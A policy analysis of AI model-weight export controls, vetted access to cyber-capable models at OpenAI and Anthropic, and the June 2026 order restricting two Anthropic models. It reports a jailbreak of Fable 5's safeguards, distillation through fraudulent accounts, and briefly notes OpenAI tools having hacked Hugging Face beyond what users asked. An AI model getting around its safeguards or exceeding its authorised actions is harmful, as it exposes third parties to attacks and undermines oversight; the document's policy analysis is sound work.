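The licence requirement applied to exports to every country, and it also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules. BIS exempted exports to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would presume that it should refuse licences for exports to companies headquartered elsewhere.

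What mattered was the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, so two organisations in the same city could get different answers.

| Recipient of the weights | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| French company's data centre in Paris | No licence, if security conditions were met |
| French company's data centre in São Paulo | No licence, if security conditions were met |
| Brazilian company's data centre in São Paulo | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |
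| Brazilian company's data centre in Paris | Licence needed, with a presumption of refusal |

Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the list. A French company could have received the weights in Warsaw, while a Polish competitor there would probably have been turned down.

The rule was less strict for individuals. Permanent regular employees of companies from the listed places, whatever their nationality, needed no deemed export licence to work with the weights. An American laboratory could therefore have kept its Chinese and Indian researchers working on its most advanced models, although a visiting student might still have needed a licence.

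### Guarding weights abroad

A company that used the exception had to keep the weights in a data centre that met the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services and passed an outside audit every year. The server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm and a response time of 15 minutes or less. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used.

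One condition required the operator to work out how much output each connection to the model needed, then cap the connection at that rate. If someone could extract the weights at that rate within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed programming interface. Copying a one-terabyte file in six months takes a steady rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out text much faster than that, so its operator would have needed the reviewed interface.

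The operator also had to vet anyone with unescorted access. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It could hire people who had worked for companies from those places after asking them extra questions about their continuing ties. Like the screening that US arms export rules sometimes allow, this vetting was based on people's ties instead of their nationality.

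Conditions like these can reduce the risk of a leak, but they would have been expensive. Few university laboratories could have met them, so in practice the exception mainly suited large cloud companies.

### The exemption for open weights

The rule did not control published weights, because it kept the exclusion for published material. Its security conditions ended with a statement that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights". People could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within set limits.

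BIS gave several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Small companies had used open weights to build some leading translation applications, and independent researchers needed them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks.

A second exclusion let developers export closed weights without a licence once a comparably strong open model existed. This built a test of foreign availability into the rule, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved.

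Suppose two closed models, A and B, were trained with 1.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. At first, a developer could match the best open model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Then somebody publishes a stronger open model, which would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match.

| Model | Before the new open model | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model A (1.5 × 10^26) | Licence needed | No licence |
| Closed model B (4 × 10^26) | Licence needed | Licence needed |
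| The new open model | Not yet released | No licence |

Model A is as useful to an attacker as it was the day before, but the attacker can now download something similar.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes this exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, and BIS used similar words in its explanation. The legal text instead compares training operations, which could produce odd results. Model A would still have been exempt if its developer had used secret methods to make it better than the new open model, while model B could have performed worse than the open model and still needed a licence. If an open model were so efficient that published methods could match it with 8 × 10^25 operations, A and B would both have stayed under control even if the open model outperformed them.

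### The guarded copy and the public copy

The obvious criticism is that the rule restricted private sharing of a model's weights but not their publication. BIS would probably have refused to let the developer of model B send its weights to a Brazilian university for safety research, but the rule would not have stopped the developer from posting them on Hugging Face.

In January 2025, BIS could reasonably argue that the companies with the strongest models were unlikely to publish their weights just to avoid paperwork, since they guarded them closely, mostly for commercial reasons. Theft was the more realistic danger, and the security conditions addressed it.

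But that answer depends on developers' choices. The rule could not delay a company willing to publish a dangerous model, and BIS promised only to keep monitoring the risk. Even without such a company, the control on any particular model might have lasted less than a year, because the release of a comparable open model would probably have ended it by then.

BIS thought it was worth delaying the spread of model weights around the world to gain time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. A delay of several months could help if someone used it to fix vulnerable software or improve screening for dangerous biological orders, but the rule did not require anyone to do either.

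### Eighteen months on the books

The rule was "immediately controversial", according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Industry and allied governments protested, though the limits on chips affected far more companies than the control on weights. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May.

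The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion about an older requirement. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operated elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 to confirm that the requirement still applied.

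The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, finally rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule deleted category 4E091 but kept a few of the old rule's provisions on chips. The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights, although the government can still use export law against particular models, as it did in June 2026.

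### Checking who rents the chips

The November 2026 rule regulates access to computing power. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but they could rent time on them in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies such access.

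Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. As before, a company's nationality depends on its headquarters and ultimate parent. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) must investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. Without the foundries' checks, a Chinese company might have its own chips made through a business in a third country.

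The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The main cut-off for a controlled chip is 4,800 units, so 2,500 chips at that level, or fewer faster ones, would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

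A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after the sale must get a licence then, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. This exemption depends on purpose, so a data centre may need to check that a customer who claims to be building a product recommendation system is not training a language model.

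The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### Computing power compared with weights

One big advantage of checking customers for computing power rather than for weights is that the provider keeps the chips. If a data centre discovers that a customer is a front for a Chinese company, it can cut off the customer's access the same day. But if the customer has already finished training a model, it may have copied the weights to its own computers.

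The check relies on finding the real owner, which the firms and banks in the shell company experiments often failed to do. A Chinese company could set up a business in Malaysia under a local director, much as the arms smugglers in Bangkok used Lu Zhang. Data centres have fewer customers to investigate, and each is worth more effort. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, 2,500 chips would bring in about $44 million a year. That would easily pay for a proper investigation, but it also gives the data centre a strong reason not to look too closely.

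The two controls also affect different people. A control on computing power can slow a company that wants to train a large model or serve one to millions of users. It does little to stop a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model, because running it takes only a few chips, far below the threshold. A control on weights aims to keep the model from such a person, but it stops working once the weights leak.

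Because the threshold is high, the rule also leaves most honest users unaffected. A student in Nairobi who rents one chip for an afternoon is far below it, whereas a nationality check on downloads would apply to that student. The rule mainly burdens data centres and Chinese companies with harmless projects, which depend on their provider getting a licence.

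## Vetted access to hosted models at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer that hosts a model can cut off a customer it no longer trusts, just as a data centre that rents out chips can. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on this ability in 2026 when they offered vetted users access to their models with the strongest hacking skills while keeping the weights.

Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing, such as a list of a program's flaws, which can be used to repair the program or to break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason restrictions had obstructed honest security work. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to keep refusing many such requests from the public but to refuse fewer from people they had vetted.

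### OpenAI's tiers

Biometric Update reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would introduce identity checks for organisations using its API, because a small minority of developers deliberately broke the company's rules.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman called the model OpenAI's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale (Fortune, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity online, and OpenAI invited some organisations to use models that refused fewer requests. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity.

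On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of vetted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who could show they worked in security could now apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model with fewer restrictions. Government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

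OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what each level of access allowed. When a user asked for a demonstration attack on a publicly known software flaw, GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary account but wrote the code for a verified one. When the user asked to run the attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused the verified account too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, prepared the attack and ran it on a test server.

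In August OpenAI split the programme, by then part of a group of security products called Daybreak, into a Blue tier and a Red tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
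|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference to these requests. It mainly helps with defensive work that OpenAI's filters would otherwise block, such as analysing malware. Red access made a large difference, but individuals can no longer apply for it. A person who passes an identity check therefore gets much less help with attacks than an organisation that passes a fuller review. OpenAI designed the test, which measured how often the models complied with requests, and this is only a rough guide to how much harm they could do.

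An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes verification based on government ID, further know-your-customer checks like those in banking, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. An outside company, Persona, runs the verification.

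The applicant also needs a hardware security key, a small device used to confirm a login. OpenAI first said individuals would need one from 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. The key makes a verified account much harder to steal with a fake login page, but the owner can still lend someone the key or use the account on their behalf.

### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic first gave access to organisations it had chosen. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, because it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

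The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

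Choosing members by how much damage an attack on them would cause is a good way to direct help where people need it, but it doesn't show that all their employees are trustworthy. That assurance has to come from the members' own security and from monitoring.

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Later that month, a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version. In October, Anthropic expanded its application scheme for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, the lowest of which is open to individuals.

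By late 2026 the two companies' gates had become much more alike.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Blue tier, after an identity check and with a hardware key | Defense Access, after an identity check that may include a selfie |
| Organisations | Blue or Red, depending on their work and a review | Any of three tiers, with more evidence for the higher ones |
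| Limits on the most sensitive access | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model | Up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access |
| Scale announced in spring 2026 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 200 organisations in Project Glasswing |
| Monitoring | Automated checks, with possible limits on use that OpenAI cannot see | Automated checks and stored data by default, with some exemptions |
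| After a refusal | Another attempt in some cases; Support cannot change the decision | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic's higher tiers require evidence that is harder to fake than a passport. A company with its own team of authorised attackers might provide a security certificate, details of the team, and a redacted report from a past test. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic therefore checks purpose as well as identity, although it still relies partly on the applicant's word.

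Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, the tier that covers the riskiest tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. A European grid operator that needed this access would therefore have to accept a review involving American officials.

### Refusals and objections

Neither company's guidance offers an appeal to an independent reviewer. OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff cannot override a decision or give details about the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Anthropic suggests that rejected applicants reapply with stronger evidence. It aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

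These arrangements leave honest users with little recourse when the check goes wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant complained of being refused even though Persona's check had succeeded and Anthropic's check had passed them immediately. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* describes a user losing access a day after approval. Two forum posts don't show how often this happens, but OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

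A broader criticism concerns the power that selective access gives the two companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm without access might lose customers to a competitor that had it. Selective access also lets the developers sell their most powerful models while telling the public that they are keeping those models from criminals.

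OpenAI presented its approach as more open. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI argued that clear criteria and strong identity checks would avoid arbitrary decisions about who could defend themselves. Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

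OpenAI's approach still involves choices. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) names some of the organisations in the programme, including Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi, Goldman Sachs and several large security companies. OpenAI also judges how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A published checklist is fairer to an unknown researcher than an invitation, but meeting it qualifies an applicant only for Blue.

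Small organisations may also lack the money or staff to use the models they are allowed to access. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

A small group used Mythos Preview without passing any check, starting on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The group shared a private channel on Discord, a messaging service, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. They reached Mythos Preview through the environment of an Anthropic contractor, and one member worked for such a contractor.

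Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found the group had used the model continuously and still had access. The access therefore lasted at least two weeks. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group's members described themselves as curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks.

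Anthropic said it was investigating. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment.

David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, which Lindner thought probably meant thousands of people. As with leaked weights, the number of people matters more than the number of organisations. Lindner also thought China must already have gained access, but he was guessing from how easily the Discord group had done so.

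Stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would probably not have stopped the group, because the weakness was at a contractor. Better monitoring might have stopped the group, which was still using the model after two weeks. Anthropic could end the access once it knew where it came from, whereas Meta could not revoke access to LLaMA's weights after they appeared on 4chan.

### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

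Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers evaded this ban through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The developers were using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a normal way for a company to make a cheaper version of its own model, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude.

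| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic and cover only the accounts it detected, so the total could be much higher. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using evidence such as IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its announcement includes no response from the three developers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with them and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter controls on chips.

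Much of the access came through commercial services that resell Claude. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts had passed an identity document check, so the case provides little evidence of how a passport check would have performed. It does show that a regional ban on ordinary accounts is easy to evade at scale. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

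A document check could make this kind of evasion more expensive. The campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, and putting all 16 million through a few accounts would have been easier to notice. If every account needed a different real person, the developers would have had to find 24,000 people or convincing forgeries. They might still have been able to afford it. At the $15 that Lu Zhang received for each signature, 24,000 people would cost $360,000, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The extra cost would matter even less to a hacker who wants help with one attack, because he needs only one account.

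### What hosting adds to an identity check

Hosting gave Anthropic a chance to find the fraudulent accounts. Tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious, even if each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

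OpenAI made its specialised models more permissive when security researchers complained about refusals, and it could make them stricter again if it found abuse. It can also withdraw a person's Trusted Access, and with it permission for risky requests, without closing their ordinary ChatGPT account.

Closing an account does not take back what the user has already received. A hacker keeps any attack code the model wrote, and a competitor keeps the answers it collected for training. Training on those answers, called distillation, can give the competitor's model some of the original model's abilities even if the weights never leave the developer. If the competitor then releases its model openly, people the original developer refused can download it.

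Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A bank that tests its own defences may not want another company to store a record of its unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company stores data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated checks on data stored by the customer. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its permissive models when it cannot store data, or when customers use another company's platform and it knows less about them.

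Identity checks do not address the danger that a model will go beyond what its user asked for. In August OpenAI was still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advised users to run these models in isolated environments and have a separate system review risky actions beforehand.

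### Separating the identity check from monitoring

An identity check can deter some people and make it harder to open many accounts. As in banking, monitoring can catch misuse by people who passed the check. Anthropic said in its announcement that it detected the distillation campaigns from patterns of use and technical traces, which is evidence that monitoring can catch misuse.

The companies have introduced identity checks and monitoring together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If Daybreak users rarely attack anyone, the identity check may have kept attackers out, monitoring may have deterred them, or few attackers may have applied. Attackers could also be using other models.

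The announcements of these programmes mostly report benefits to defenders, and none gives a figure for misuse prevented. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and OpenAI can show that its specialised models refuse fewer requests. These results are useful, but the companies could have achieved many of them even if the gate had stopped no criminals, because the partners would have found the same flaws.

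Better evidence would include how many verified accounts each company closed for confirmed abuse, and what share of all verified accounts these were. Each company could compare that share with the rate before it introduced the check, or with the rate among unverified users who made similar requests. Either comparison would be imperfect, because verification changes who applies and a company that watches accounts with fewer restrictions more closely will find more abuse in them.

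The hardware key requirement would be easier to test. OpenAI could report how many verified accounts thieves took over in the months before and after it began. This would show whether the keys protected legitimate accounts, but not whether the original identity checks had admitted the right people.

### The head start for defenders

Both programmes are based on what security researchers call differential access. A developer gives defenders a powerful tool before attackers can get anything similar, so that defenders have time to repair their systems. The level of access depends on how dangerous the model is, how securely an applicant can use it, and how many people depend on the applicant's work. A weak model might be open to everyone, and the most dangerous one to only a few organisations.

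The main argument for vetted access is that refusing everyone would leave defenders who follow the rules with worse tools than attackers. Attackers can use open-weight models that are only slightly behind the leading ones, steal a better model, or build their own if they work for a wealthy government. A small programme can also protect many people who never use the model, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

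Like Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3, this works only if users can install the fixes in time. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also said these abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

The actual head start may have been shorter. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. If that model was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, Glasswing's first partners had less than five months before anyone could download a comparable model, and the members who joined in June had less than three.

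Suppose a company needs seven months to fix a serious flaw: one to find it, one to confirm it, two to write and test a repair, and three to get most customers to install it. With a 12-month head start, the company finishes five months early. If the head start is only five months, attackers get two months to look for customers who have not updated. Publishing the repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

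A cloud company that runs its own servers might repair a flaw in days, while a hospital with old equipment might take years or depend on a supplier that no longer exists. Finding more flaws helps neither if nobody has time to repair them. Anthropic identified checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

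The head start also depends on the right defenders getting access in time. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Two months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had announced access for about 200 organisations.

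## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest hosted models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI programs called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders.

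Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. According to an official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply,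 according to a later lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older ones running. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when they went offline, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

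### The exemption of 26 June

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. Quartz (2026) puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

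Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. This order is understandable because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to the general public.

The exemption also made a foreign user's employer matter more than their nationality for access to Mythos 5. The AI Diffusion Rule had similarly let permanent employees of approved companies work with model weights regardless of nationality. The table applies the two letters to five people who might want to use Mythos 5, assuming, as Commerce did, that using a hosted model counts as an export.

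| User | Letter of 12 June | Letter of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No licence | No licence |
| Green-card holder in Ohio | No licence | No licence |
| French engineer on a work visa, at a listed bank in Ohio | Licence needed | No licence |
| French engineer on a work visa, at an unlisted bank in Ohio | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| US citizen in Paris with no listed employer | Licence apparently needed, since the letter covered every destination | The same |

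In practice, even the citizen in Ohio lost access on 12 June and got it back two weeks later only by working for a listed organisation.

### The withdrawal and its conditions

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that exports of either model, including deemed exports, no longer required a licence. Anthropic confirmed this the same day and restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. At the time of its announcement, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Glasswing's other members, some of them foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5.

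*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. It would give government partners early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its misuse reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for government research.

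Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

The government had demanded a licence for every foreigner but settled for a better filter on requests and closer supervision of the developer, neither of which sorted users by nationality.

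### The security case for the order

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 was the same model, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A jailbreak that removed the safeguards would have given anyone with an account the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

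*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version of events, as set out by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and it refused. On this account, the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

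The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June gave another reason, saying that the government wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. Anthropic had made the same argument for a head start for Project Glasswing, but here the government wanted the head start for itself.

Lutnick also warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This gives some support to a worldwide rule, because a rule limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade. An agency in Beijing would be unlikely to open an account under its own name when it could use a front company in Singapore, and Chinese developers had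 already reached Claude through resellers and thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Officials also had to act before they knew how serious the problem was, because they had evidence of one bypass and could not tell whether others would follow. Suspending a hosted model for a few weeks is reversible, while a successful attack on a power grid may do lasting damage. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticizes the order's legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gave some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence.

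### How much the jailbreak added

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If that is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon found was close to zero.

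The company also argued that the technique had reached only the outer layer of Fable 5's defences. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, such as reviewing ordinary code, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still obtains little of use. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, would open up a range of dangerous abilities at once. No tester had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, though Anthropic expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

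Anthropic had a large commercial interest in these findings. Its tests covered only what was in Amazon's report, so a skilled attacker might have been able to take the technique further. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, one part of the department judged the original safeguards very differently from the officials who ordered the restriction.

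Anthropic was already monitoring for misuse. It kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it lost some goodwill with customers by doing so. It warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale could have given the two sides something more definite to argue about in June, but it would rate the models of the companies writing it.

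Even a serious jailbreak would not have made nationality a good test of who should have access. An American criminal could use the same technique, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The order also covered Canadian programmers and British government researchers, whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

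Anthropic was already in court with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said it was unclear why Commerce had chosen Anthropic, and that this had led some people to suspect the company was a target.

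The evidence for that suspicion is circumstantial, and there is also some evidence against it. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after telling officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, complained that the process was not "optimal". The administration was evidently worried about more than one company's models. The difference was that OpenAI agreed to a limited release, while Anthropic, on the government's account, had refused to pause a release.

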